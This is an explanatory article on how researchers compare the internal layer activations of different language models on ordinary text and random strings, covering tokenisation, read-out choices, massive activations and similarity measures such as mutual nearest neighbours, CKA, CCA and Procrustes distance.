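# Comparing the layers of different language models on random and out-of-distribution inputs

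## Layers, activations and the question of shared structure

A language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Google, Meta, Mistral and other companies have each trained their own, with different designs and in separate training runs. A model computes a long series of intermediate results between the input text and the output probabilities, and anyone can record these if the company has released the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Researchers use these records to test whether two models that nobody built to resemble each other still arrive at similar intermediate results for the same text. They feed both models the same inputs, record what each computes at every stage, and compare all the stages of one with all the stages of the other. They mostly use ordinary text. Strings of random characters give rather different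 results, which helps to show where the similarity comes from.

### From text to activations

Most current language models are decoder-only transformers, which produce text from left to right, one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a few characters. A fixed procedure called the tokeniser splits text into tokens before the network processes it. Model families use different tokenisers, so two models may receive the same sentence as different token sequences.

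Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe what happens next. The model replaces each token with a vector, a list of *d* numbers, which it looks up in a table. Each vector then passes through *L* layers in turn. A layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and the feed-forward part (also MLP, for multi-layer perceptron) transforms what has gathered at a single position. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it, so that, if x(ℓ) stands for the vector after layer ℓ and we leave out some rescaling steps,

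x(ℓ) = x(ℓ−1) + attention update(ℓ) + MLP update(ℓ).

The vector after layer ℓ is therefore the original token vector plus everything that layers 1 to ℓ have added to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and usually trace this view of transformers to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The vector after layer 11 is the vector after layer 10 plus one more round of updates, so adjacent layers of the same model tend to look alike when compared, whatever the model has learned.

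After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard function (softmax) turns the scores into probabilities. Only the vector at the last position is used to predict the next token. In these models, no position can attend to later ones, so only the last position has access to the whole input. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a study of how models encode cause and effect, takes its measurements there for this reason. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (Wolfram and Schein, 2025), the central study comparing layers across models, also takes one vector per layer at the last token of each text.

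A layer is one full transformer block, attention and MLP together. Its activation is the vector in the residual stream after that block, for one input at one token position. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon, a model with 32 layers and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide, so a single text yields 32 activations of 4,096 numbers each at its last token. A layer's representation is the set of its activations for a set of inputs, say 2,048 news articles. The distinction matters for comparing models because only a representation contains relations between inputs, though many writers, including Ferrando and colleagues, use "activation" and "representation" interchangeably.

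A feature is a property of the input that a model encodes in its activations and can use in later computation, such as that the text is in German or that a quotation is still open. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on neural network internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) require that the feature's activity predict whether the property is present, and that it be causally relevant, so that raising or suppressing it changes the model's behaviour in the matching way. The second condition is much harder to meet. Researchers can often detect a property in the activations without knowing whether the model uses it.

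Finally, relative depth is a layer's number divided by the number of layers in its model, which puts models of different lengths on one scale. The 24 models that Wolfram and Schein compare have between 16 and 80 layers. Layer 16 is the final layer of the smallest Llama model in their set, at a relative depth of 1.0, but only a fifth of the way through the largest, at 0.2. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) provide independent evidence in *Towards Universality* that this scale is sensible. They matched features between Pythia-160M, a transformer with 12 layers, and a 24-layer Mamba model of the same size class. Mamba is a different architecture that has no attention and carries information forward in a running state. A feature in layer ℓ of Pythia most often had its counterpart at around layer 2ℓ of the Mamba model, which is about the same relative depth.

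### Why two models' numbers do not line up

Suppose that two models have processed the same article and we have one activation from each. For many pairs of models, we can't compare the activations number by number because they are lists of different lengths. An activation has 768 numbers in Pythia-160M and 4,096 in Gaperon.

Even if two models' activation vectors had the same length, their coordinates could not be compared directly, because the axes are largely arbitrary. Ferrando and colleagues show why with a network of just two matrices, f(x) = xW₁W₂. If the intermediate result xW₁ is rotated with a matrix O and the inverse rotation is put in front of W₂, the network computes xW₁OO⁻¹W₂. This equals the original output, although all the intermediate numbers may have changed. The residual stream is in roughly this situation because no nonlinear function acts on each of its numbers separately,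 so two models could do the same computation without having any coordinates in common. Inside an MLP, such a function does act on each number, which gives the individual axes a role.

In practice, however, some coordinates of the residual stream are special. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) tentatively attributes this to Adam, a common training algorithm that normalises its updates separately for each coordinate. These special coordinates are of little use for comparing models, because if coordinate 300 stands out in one model, there is still no reason to expect coordinate 300 to stand out in another.

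Wang and colleagues measured how poorly unit-by-unit comparison works. For each MLP neuron in Pythia, they found the Mamba unit whose activity correlated with it most strongly, and these best correlations averaged 0.29. They then extracted features from both models with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that express an activation as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. The same search among these features gave an average of 0.68, while a random control almost never averaged above 0.2. The neuron comparison is a little unfair because Mamba has no real equivalent of an MLP neuron. Even so, the models evidently share a good deal of structure that comparing individual units misses.

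Comparing relations among inputs avoids this problem. For example, a model with a stream only two numbers wide might assign three texts P, Q and R the activations (1, 0), (0.9, 0.1) and (0, 1). A second model might rotate these by 90 degrees, to give (0, 1), (−0.1, 0.9) and (−1, 0). None of the coordinates match, but in both models P is close to Q and far from R. The same comparison would still make sense if the second model's stream were a thousand numbers wide. Wolfram and Schein base their score on relations of this kind. For each text, they find the ten other texts nearest to it in each of two layers, then count how many of the ten the layers have in common.

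However, such a score cannot show which directions the two models use to encode what they share. Inputs can have identical neighbours in two layers even when the layers use unrelated directions, and some of what people hope to gain from shared structure depends on those directions.

### The universality hypothesis

Those hopes come from interpretability, the field that tries to work out what neural networks compute internally. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) report in *Zoom In* that they spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons and had only begun to understand a single image-recognition model. If researchers had to start from scratch on each new model, they would never catch up.

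In the same essay they proposed what is now called the universality hypothesis, that independently trained networks learn the same features and connect them in the same ways. They called the claim speculative and their evidence anecdotal. They had mainly found two kinds of simple feature, curve detectors and detectors for the border between coarse and fine patterns, in four different image networks. If the hypothesis were true in its strongest sense, they wrote, researchers could draw up something like a periodic table of features and look for its entries in every model. If it were mostly false, researchers would have to pick a handful of models that matter to society and hope that these "stop changing every year".

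*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) supposes that language models trained on similar data draw on one common space of features. If so, researchers could find a direction in a small model and use it to steer a large one. Barez and colleagues, writing about interpretability as a tool for AI safety, caution that without strong universality, even a complete understanding of one model may not carry over to another.

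They also distinguish two claims that are easy to confuse. Weak universality holds if different models solve a task with the same kind of computation, even if they encode the intermediate steps differently. Strong universality requires the representations themselves to converge on a common form. They think the weak claim has decent support, because attention patterns, features and circuits (groups of connected features that do a job together) recur across models. The evidence for the strong claim comes mostly from representational similarity scores, and recent work has found those results fragile. Comparing layers across models produces the same kind of score, so its results are open to the same doubt.

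Individual studies give mixed evidence on whether different models share structure. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) follows five GPT-2 models trained from scratch and finds neurons whose activity correlates highly across models. These neurons appear early, and over 80% of them are still universal at later stages of training, but all five models have the same architecture. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* examines how models from several families, with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, compare two numbers. Within the Qwen family, a small set of attention heads carries the relevant signal consistently across sizes. In the other families, the information emerges much earlier and is spread over many components, although the models behave similarly on the task. For this task, even the weak claim seems to hold only within a family.

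Olah and colleagues raised a further difficulty that affects the choice of inputs. One network might have a detector for the texture of fur and another a detector for the bodies of dogs. On ordinary photographs the two will mostly be active together, so they will correlate well even though they are different features. Telling them apart requires unusual pictures, such as fur with no dog in it, because more ordinary photographs would not help much.

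### Why use meaningless inputs

Text has the same problem, perhaps to a greater degree. A newspaper article has a meaning, a topic, grammar and a surface form (its length, punctuation and last few characters), and these vary together. Football reports share a vocabulary, a typical sentence style and often a page layout. If two layers both place two football reports close together, any of these features could be the reason.

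Wolfram and Schein found an example of this in one layer of a Llama model, where the nearest neighbours of an article on ice climbing were pieces about US politics, a criminal prosecution and a baking quiz. The same three were nearest in a layer of one of Google's Gemma models. Many of the texts end with an invitation to follow somebody on Twitter, so the agreement between the layers, though real, quite possibly had nothing to do with what the articles were about.

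A random string removes most of the possible reasons for two layers to agree. Wolfram and Schein generate strings of 100 characters, each drawn independently and uniformly from letters, digits and punctuation. These strings have no topic, grammar or meaning. If two layers still agree on which strings are alike, the agreement must come from which characters occur, where they occur and how the tokeniser groups them. The use of artificial inputs is older than language models. Olah and colleagues list synthetic stimuli among the classic methods of visual neuroscience, and they tested their curve detectors on artificial curves with varying orientation, curvature and background.

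Random strings are out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs of a kind that is rare or absent in a model's training data. When layers from two models disagree on such strings, the disagreement alone is not enough to determine whether the strings failed to activate features the models share, or whether each model behaves in its own peculiar way so far from its training data. The tokeniser may also complicate the comparison, since its influence may well be larger on random strings than on prose. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) measures how quickly the output of nine embedding models (models that turn a text into a single vector) degrades as the text becomes noisier. All nine degrade at nearly the same rate when whole words are missing, but the rates vary widely when the noise is at the level of characters. The study's subtitle describes tokenisation as the hidden variable.

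Wolfram and Schein find that on ordinary web text, layers at similar relative depths in different models agree most on which texts are alike. On random strings, this pattern disappears. Early and late layers still agree strongly across models, including early layers of one model with late layers of another, but the middle layers of different models have little in common.

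## Choosing the inputs and recording the activations

Before comparing layers, researchers must choose which texts to give the models and which of the resulting vectors to keep. Either choice can create or hide agreement between two models. For ordinary text, Wolfram and Schein sample 2,048 texts from OpenWebText, a public dataset of mostly news articles. Unusual text offers more options, which differ in what they remove from ordinary language.

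### Kinds of unusual input

| Input | How to make it | What it removes | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | Draw every character independently and uniformly | Words, grammar, topic, meaning | Which characters occur and where; length in characters |
| Random tokens | Draw entries from a tokeniser's vocabulary | Grammar, topic, overall meaning | Familiar word pieces; length in tokens |
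| Shuffled text | Cut a text into blocks and reorder them | Order beyond the block, and so most grammar and argument | Which words occur and how often; much of the topic |
| Repeated tokens | Write one token, or a short sequence, many times over | All variety within the input | The identity of the token; the repetition itself |
| Translations | Give one model a passage and the other its translation | Shared spelling and vocabulary | Meaning; names, numbers, some punctuation |
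| Corrupted text | Delete, swap or replace some characters or words | Part of the spelling or some of the words | Most of the meaning and layout, if the damage is light |

A result on shuffled text means little without the block size, which determines how much of the original word order survives. Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, cut texts of 1,024 tokens into equal blocks and put the blocks in random order. They then computed BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences survive from the original. It was 0.86 with blocks of 16 tokens, 0.42 with blocks of four and 0.03 with single tokens. When two models have different tokenisers, shuffling words is safer than shuffling tokens, because both models then receive the same text.

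For translations, Wolfram and Schein use a collection of books in English and German, giving one model the English text and the other the German. This only makes sense for models that can process both languages. For corrupted text, the main choice is whether to damage words or characters. Removing a word leaves most of the sentence's other tokens unchanged, but a single wrong letter can change how the tokeniser splits the word containing it.

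### What a tokeniser does to random strings

Most language models use a tokeniser based on byte-pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary by starting with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merging the most frequent adjacent pair in a large sample of text. Common sequences such as "tion" end up as one token. A random string contains few common sequences, so the tokeniser splits it into many short tokens.

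Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Secret Leakage Risks in Code LLMs*, studied how tokenisers split random strings because code models sometimes memorise passwords and access keys, which resemble such strings. The tokeniser of one code model, DeepSeek Coder, splits the 21-character string "jQ68fBxoQcutl5fS1vuY1" into 17 tokens, of which 14 are single characters and the others are "xo", "vu" and, by chance, the English word "cut". At that rate, a 100-character string would become about 80 tokens, but the number varies by string and model.

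Chen and colleagues also took 76 characters that are common in access keys, formed every possible pair, and checked whether each pair became one token or two. In both DeepSeek Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder, a pair usually becomes one token if it consists of two lowercase letters, two capitals, two symbols, or a letter and a symbol. There are many exceptions, and no simple rule predicts them all.

Suppose a random string ends in "Uc". Tokenizers don't usually keep a capital and the lowercase letter after it together, so "Uc" may be one token in one model and two in another. In the first model, the last position starts from the vector for "Uc". In the second, it starts from the vector for "c", and attention has to bring in the "U" from the previous position. So before the first layer, the first model groups the string with others that end in the token "Uc", while the second groups it with all strings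 that end in the token "c". The split can vary even within one model, because the "U" may merge with the character before it.

The size of the input set also matters. If the strings use the 94 printable characters on an English keyboard (52 letters, 10 digits and 32 punctuation marks), each of 2,048 strings shares its last character with about 22 others on average, and its last two characters with only 0.23. A list of ten nearest neighbours can therefore fill up with strings that have the same last character, but hardly ever with strings that share the last two.

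Random tokens are harder to use across model families. A tokeniser converts text into numbers, each of which refers to an entry in the model's vocabulary. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) gives vocabulary sizes of 32,000 for Llama 2 7B, 128,256 for Llama 3 8B and 152,064 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Token 100,000 therefore does not exist in Llama 2, and it need not be the same piece of text in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5.

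One option is to draw tokens from one vocabulary, convert them to text and give that text to both models. The second tokeniser would split the text in its own way, and even the first may not recover the original tokens. For example, adjacent "c" and "ut" tokens may well come back as "cut". Another option is to draw only from entries that both vocabularies contain and feed in the token IDs directly. Both models then receive the same pieces, though possibly in splits that neither tokeniser would ever produce. Random characters avoid the problem of defining a common input, so they are more practical for models from different families, but they don't make the token sequences equal.

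### Where in the block to record

Researchers usually record activations at the end of each block. Viswanathan and colleagues do too, and they count the token vectors from the lookup table as layer 0. This convention gives 33 vectors for each token in a model with 32 layers, so it is easy to be off by one when matching layers between studies.

Activations can be recorded at the end of the block in every model. In Llama, Mistral and OPT, one could also record them between attention and the MLP, because the MLP works on a stream that already includes the attention update. Pythia has no such point because it computes both updates in parallel and then adds them. The Mamba model in Wolfram and Schein's set doesn't have one either.

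A researcher could also record only the update that a layer adds. This would emphasise what is new at that layer, whereas recording the stream at the end of the block emphasises what has persisted from earlier layers.

### The last token or an average

A text of *T* tokens has *T* activations at each layer, h₁ to h_T, but the comparison needs a single vector for each layer. The last-token read-out uses h_T, and the averaged read-out (also called mean pooling) uses (h₁ + … + h_T)/T.

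The last token is usually chosen because it has access to the whole text, but its activation is also used to predict the next token, so it represents information relevant to that prediction more strongly. Wolfram and Schein found that early and late layers group random strings by their last few characters, which are at or just before the last token's position. Reading the activation at that position probably contributes to this grouping. In an average over 80 tokens, the last token would have a direct weight of only one eightieth.

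An average has the opposite bias because it treats every token equally, which dilutes any signal present in only a few of them (*Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, 2026). Taking the maximum of each coordinate over all tokens preserves such signals but is more sensitive to outliers. In that study's tests on detecting environmental, social and governance themes in text, the last token worked best for the environmental theme and the maximum worked best for the other two.

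Other studies are less favourable to the last token. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that averages and maxima behave similarly across model families, while last-token results can be unstable and depend on the model. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) reports that informal tests with last-token activations showed the same patterns as combining several final tokens, only weaker. If this also holds for comparisons between models, a low last-token score may partly reflect a noisy read-out.

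The choice of which tokens' activations to use can even reverse a result. Viswanathan and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension of activations, roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary. Using all the tokens within a text, they found that shuffling raises it. Earlier work that used the last tokens of many texts found that shuffling lowers it. These results don't contradict each other, because the first measures how tokens vary within a text and the second measures how texts vary.

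### A few positions with very large activations

Averaging has another problem, which is specific to transformers. In most of the models studied, a handful of tokens have enormous values, known as massive activations, in a few coordinates. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) uses a common definition, which requires the largest value to exceed 100 and be at least 1,000 times the median. The same tokens tend to be attention sinks, which means many later positions direct much of their attention to these tokens regardless of what the tokens mean.

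Massive activations occur most often at the first token. Sun and colleagues put each vocabulary entry of seven Llama and Qwen models in first position, and over 98% of them produced massive activations there, though they rarely did so elsewhere. Full stops and line breaks can also produce them. The large values appear after one or two early updates, remain in the residual stream because each layer only adds to it, and vanish when a late layer adds roughly the same values with the opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, they appear in layer 2 and disappear in layer 31 of 32. Researchers still disagree about the mechanism. Sun and colleagues describe the MLP as amplifying one particular direction, while *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the effect to a single coordinate of the MLP's input and argues that an earlier explanation holds for only a few models.

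Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, analyzed how one such token affects the activations of a whole text. Many models expect a special start token before the text, and in the middle layers of the models they studied, this token's activation grew by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. They prove that a single direction accounts for at least M/(M + R) of the total squared length of the activation vectors, where M is the squared length of the start token's vector and R is the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. If the start token's vector is 1,000 times as long as each of 99 others, that share is more than 99.9%.

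If a typical activation has length 1, the start token's activation has length 1,000. In an average over 100 tokens, the start token contributes a vector of length 10, and the other 99 tokens together contribute a vector of length at most about 1. Because the start token comes first and can't attend to later tokens, its activation is the same for every text. The averages for any two texts therefore point in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.98 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular).

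The remaining differences still determine which texts are neighbours, but length now plays a part. Dividing by *T* doesn't change a vector's direction, so the average has the same direction as the sum of the start token's vector and all the others. A longer text adds more terms to that sum, which usually moves it further from the start token's direction. This happens only between the layer where the large values arise and the layer where they vanish, so averaging could produce a difference between middle and outer layers that is unrelated to what the model has computed about the text. Leaving the start token out of the average removes most of the effect, but not the part due to punctuation. Owen and colleagues also found massive activations on ordinary words such as "cold" in Falcon-7B and two Gemma 3 models, so removing the obvious positions will not always be enough.

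Recording only the last token's activations mostly avoids this, but not when the text ends in a full stop or line break that has massive activations. Sun and colleagues show that such tokens become nearly identical vectors after normalisation, so they would retain little that distinguishes one text from another.

### Start tokens and centring

Some tokenisers add a start token automatically and others do not, so two models may differ in this by accident. Owen and colleagues tested models with and without the token. Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B had massive activations only with it, and all the Gemma models predicted text worse without it. Including the start token keeps a model that was trained with one closer to its normal operation. Leaving it out gives models from different families more nearly the same input, but in Llama and Qwen models the first token of the text then tends to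 take over the start token's role. In a random string, this may cause later positions to lose much of the information about the first character.

Centring means subtracting the average activation over the whole input set from each activation. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues note in their 2023 survey, *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, that shifting all activations by the same amount preserves the distances between them but not necessarily the angles. Wolfram and Schein define neighbours by cosine distance, which depends on angles, so centring could change their neighbour lists. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98. If the average over the whole set is (10, 0), centring turns them into (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions.

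Centring subtracts the average activation over the inputs, which helps when a large component shared by all the inputs hides the differences between them. Without centring, the comparison stays closer to the model's original activations. The average must come from the input set under study, because an average from web text would leave a large component shared by all the random strings. Each centred activation therefore depends on the other inputs in the set.

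### Storage and the number of comparisons

Viswanathan and colleagues study four models with 32 layers and a stream 4,096 numbers wide. For a model of this size, storing one activation per layer for 2,048 inputs at two bytes per number takes

2,048 × 32 × 4,096 × 2 bytes = 536,870,912 bytes,

or about 0.54 GB. Keeping all 80 or so tokens of each random string would take about 43 GB, which is one practical reason to choose a read-out before recording anything.

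The common two-byte format float16 can't hold numbers above about 65,500. The massive activations of Gemma 3 models exceed this limit, so Owen and colleagues ran those models with four bytes per number. Overflow appears as infinite or undefined values in a few coordinates.

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and Gemma-2-9B has 42, so comparing every layer of one with every layer of the other gives 32 × 42 = 1,344 pairs. With a score based on neighbours, the neighbour search runs only once per layer, or 74 times in all. Scoring each pair then requires just comparing two lists of neighbours for each input.

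### Mistakes that imitate or hide agreement

Duplicate inputs have identical activations to each other at every layer of both models, so each is always among the other's nearest neighbours. With lists of ten neighbours, every input that has a duplicate will therefore have at least one neighbour in common between any two layers, even unrelated ones. Duplicates show up as distances of zero, or very close to it, at every depth. Web text contains duplicates such as reposted articles and standard notices, but two random strings of 100 characters will almost never be identical.

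If inputs differ in length, two layers may appear similar simply because both place texts of similar length near each other. A researcher can check for this by testing whether neighbours have more similar token counts than inputs picked at random. Giving every input the same number of characters doesn't remove the problem, because random strings of 100 characters still differ in their number of tokens. Viswanathan and colleagues avoided it by keeping only the 2,244 texts that had at least 1,024 tokens under all four of their tokenisers and cutting each to its first 1,024 tokens.

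Cutting each text to its first 1,024 tokens works well for studying one model at a time, but it causes a problem when comparing models with different tokenisers. The same number of tokens covers more text under one tokeniser than under another, so the last token may come from a different sentence in each model. Last-token agreement would then probably be low at all depths, which could wrongly suggest that the models have little in common. Cutting the texts by characters before tokenising prevents this error, and printing the last few words that each model received makes it easy to spot.

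Padding can cause a similar problem. To process several inputs at once, programs often pad the shorter ones with dummy tokens. If these come at the end and the program reads the final position, it records the activation of a dummy token. A group of short inputs whose activations are all unusually close together is a sign of this error.

Finally, many inputs may end in the same way. News articles often end with a full stop, and many of Wolfram and Schein's web texts end with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. The simplest check is to compare, at each layer, the proportion of an input's neighbours that share its last token with the proportion in the whole set. At layer 0, in models that add no position information to the token vectors, all inputs with the same last token have exactly the same last-token activation, so they are tied as nearest neighbours. Software often breaks such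 ties by the order of the inputs in the file. If it does so for both models, their choices among the tied inputs will seem to agree only because of the file order.

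## Scoring the similarity of two layers

A layer's recorded activations form a table with one row per input and one column per coordinate. For two layers, the rows of their tables X and Y correspond to the same *n* inputs in the same order, but the tables often have different numbers of columns. A similarity measure turns X and Y into one number. Dozens of measures exist, and they can rank the same pairs of layers quite differently, largely because they differ in which changes to a table leave the score unchanged.

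### Changes that should not matter

A measure is invariant to a change if applying it to X or Y never alters the score. In their survey, Klabunde and colleagues list the changes researchers usually consider. Reordering the columns or applying the same rotation to every row preserves all distances and angles between inputs. Multiplying every number by the same factor preserves angles and scales all distances equally. Adding the same vector to every row, as centring does, preserves only distances. A general invertible linear transformation can stretch some directions and shrink others, which can alter both distances and angles.

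Almost all researchers want a similarity score to stay the same when a layer's neurons are reordered, and most want the same for rotation. They disagree about stretching. Some argue that the score should ignore it because the next layer could undo it, just as it could undo a rotation. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) reply in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that stretching affects training, because gradient descent learns first along the directions in which its inputs vary most. They also show that two networks trained from different random starting weights have similar largest principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. A measure that ignores stretching gives this agreement no more weight than agreement in the smallest components.

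### Mutual k-nearest neighbours

Wolfram and Schein use lists of *k* = 10 neighbours and cosine distance. The distance between activations u and v is 1 − (u·v)/(|u||v|), or one minus their cosine similarity. To score layer A of one model against layer B of another on 2,048 texts:

1. Take one text and compute its distance in layer A to each of the other 2,047.
2. Keep the ten nearest.
3. Do the same for this text in layer B.
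4. Count the texts that appear on both lists and divide by ten.
5. Repeat for every text and average the results.

As a formula, with Nᴬ(i) for the list of input i in layer A,

mutual k-NN = (1/(k·n)) Σᵢ |Nᴬ(i) ∩ Nᴮ(i)|.

For the ice-climbing article, the lists from layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B share seven texts, so this article contributes 0.7 to the average.

With cosine distance, rotating a table, rescaling it, or changing the length of each activation separately does not change the score, but centring the table can. With Euclidean distance, centring does not affect the score, but the lengths of individual activations do.

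The score depends only on which neighbours are in each list. Swapping the first and tenth neighbours has no effect, but moving a neighbour from tenth place to eleventh lowers the score as much as moving it to last place.

### Linear CKA and representational similarity analysis

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses the similarities between all pairs of inputs. After subtracting the column averages from X and Y, one computes XXᵀ, an *n* × *n* table of the dot products between inputs in the first layer, and YYᵀ for the second. Linear CKA is the cosine similarity between these two tables, with each read as one long list of numbers. Kornblith and colleagues show that this equals

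CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. Rotating a table, rescaling it or adding a constant vector leaves it unchanged, but stretching individual directions does not.

Another version uses a Gaussian kernel, which replaces each dot product with exp(−d²/2σ²), where *d* is the distance between the two vectors. A small σ makes nearby pairs count for more.

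Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, measures the distance between every pair of inputs in each layer and then correlates the two lists of distances. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (Bo, Soni et al., 2024) correlates them with Kendall's τ, which depends only on the order of the distances. τ is the number of pairs of distances that are in the same order in both layers minus the number in opposite order, all divided by the total number of pairs.

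The invariances of RSA depend on the distance it uses. With Euclidean distance, they are the same as for linear CKA. Bo and colleagues instead use one minus the correlation between two activations. Rotating a table can then change the score, because the correlation subtracts the average of each activation's coordinates from that activation, and those averages change under rotation, though not when the columns are reordered.

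### Five inputs by hand

Suppose two models each place five inputs at positive points on a line. The example uses ordinary distance, with *k* = 2, because the cosine distance between any two positive numbers is zero.

| Input | Position in A | Position in B | Two nearest in A | Two nearest in B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1, 3 | 1, 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 10 | 1, 2 | 4, 5 | 0 |
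| 4 | 7 | 11 | 3, 5 | 3, 5 | 2 |
| 5 | 12 | 15 | 3, 4 | 3, 4 | 2 |

The lists agree in 8 of 10 places, so the mutual k-NN score is 0.8. With so few inputs, even unrelated layers would average 0.5, so this score is weaker evidence of similarity than it seems.

For linear CKA, the average positions are 4.6 and 7.6. After subtracting them, the squares add up to 97.2 in A and 161.2 in B, and the products of matching positions add up to 114.2. With only one column per model, CKA is simply the squared correlation:

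114.2² / (97.2 × 161.2) ≈ 0.83.

The two scores are nearly equal, but they measure different things. The whole loss in mutual k-NN comes from input 3, which is near inputs 1 and 2 in model A and near inputs 4 and 5 in model B. Input 2 loses nothing, although input 3 has moved from a distance of 2 to a distance of 8, because input 3 is still its second-nearest neighbour. This change in distance does lower CKA, which would be 0.98 without input 3. But a CKA of 0.83 doesn't show whether one input moved a long way or all five moved a little. The average mutual k-NN score has the same weakness, so the overlap for each input is also worth checking.

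Adding a sixth input at position 1,000 in both models raises CKA above 0.999, because that input's distance from the others dominates every sum. Mutual k-NN rises only to 0.83, and the two models still share no neighbours for input 3.

The original five inputs have ten pairwise distances, which form 45 pairs. In 35 of these pairs, the same distance is larger in both models, and in the other ten the order is reversed, so the RSA score is τ = (35 − 10)/45 ≈ 0.56. Scores from different measures are not on a common scale, so an RSA of 0.56 doesn't mean less agreement than a CKA of 0.83.

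### Canonical correlation and its variants

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of the columns of X and a weighted sum of the columns of Y that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. It then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until the narrower table has no columns left. If ρᵢ is the correlation of the i-th pair and *p* the number of columns in the narrower table, the score is either

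(1/p) Σᵢ ρᵢ  or  (1/p) Σᵢ ρᵢ².

Any invertible linear transformation leaves the score unchanged, because the weights can compensate for it.

This flexibility makes CCA fail when there are fewer inputs than dimensions. Suppose X has 2,048 rows and 4,096 columns. Finding weights for X's columns that produce a given list of 2,048 numbers means solving 2,048 equations with 4,096 unknowns, which is always possible if no row of X is a combination of the others. Weighted sums of X's columns can therefore reproduce any weighted sum of Y's columns, so every correlation is 1, whatever the models have learned. Centring the tables removes one dimension, but the correlations are still 1.

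Kornblith and colleagues prove that every measure with this invariance has the same problem. Let X and Y be tables of the same size, with linearly independent rows and at least as many columns as rows. Adding rows can extend them to square, invertible matrices X′ and Y′. Then A = X′⁻¹Y′ is invertible and XA = Y. Since multiplying by an invertible matrix doesn't change the score, the measure must give X and Y the same score against any third table.

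Wolfram and Schein's 2,048 texts would therefore be too few for CCA on any model whose residual stream has at least 2,048 dimensions. Even 8,192 texts would be too few for a model with 4,096 dimensions, because unrelated layers would still have an average squared correlation of about 0.5.

Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) reduces the problem by applying CCA only to each layer's largest principal components, typically enough of them to explain 99% of the variance. It is still invariant to rotation and rescaling, but it is invariant to a general linear transformation only if the transformation leaves the retained components the same. If massive activations put more than 99% of the variance in one direction, SVCCA discards all the other directions.

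Kornblith and colleagues tested the measures on ten image networks with the same design but different random starting weights. For each layer of one network, they found the most similar layer in another and checked whether it was the corresponding one. Linear CKA was right 99.3% of the time, SVCCA at most 15.1% and CCA at most 10.6%. People often cite this result in favour of CKA, but a similar test on translation transformers gave different results. When they recorded activations after the residual connection, which is closest to recording at the end of a block, linear CKA found the right layer 73.6% of the time and CCA with squared correlations 95.2%. CKA with a Gaussian kernel reached 98.1% at its best setting. The transformer test used 75,804 tokens, probably many more than the layers had dimensions, which removes CCA's main handicap.

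### Procrustes distance

The Procrustes distance measures how far apart the inputs remain after one has rotated one table to fit the other as closely as possible. Usually one first centres both tables and rescales each so that its squared entries add up to 1. If one table has fewer columns, one can fill it up with zeros. The distance *d* is then given by

d² = min ‖X − YQ‖² = 2 − 2‖XᵀY‖*,

where Q ranges over all rotations and reflections, and ‖·‖* is the sum of a matrix's singular values (the factors by which it stretches its main directions). Rotating, shifting or rescaling a table makes no difference to the result.

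In the five-input example, *d*² is about 0.18 and *d* about 0.42. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) reports *d*², where lower means more similar, while Bo and colleagues report 1 − *d*, which would be 0.58 here. Procrustes values from two papers are directly comparable only if both use the same convention.

Procrustes distance and CKA both depend on the singular values of XᵀY, but Procrustes adds them up and CKA adds up their squares. If one singular value is ten times another, it counts ten times as much in Procrustes and a hundred times as much in CKA.

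### Information imbalance

Information imbalance is based on neighbours, like mutual k-NN, but has no cut-off at *k*. For each input i, one finds its single nearest neighbour in layer A, j(i), and looks up the rank r of that neighbour in layer B, where 1 is the nearest. Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, define it as

Δ(A→B) = (2/n²) Σᵢ r(i, j(i)).

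If the layers are unrelated, the average rank is n/2 and Δ is 1. If every nearest neighbour stays the nearest, Δ is 2/n, which is close to 0 for large sets. In the five-input example, the ranks are 1, 1, 3, 1 and 1, so Δ is 0.56, compared with 0.4 for perfect agreement. Δ is also 0.56 in the other direction.

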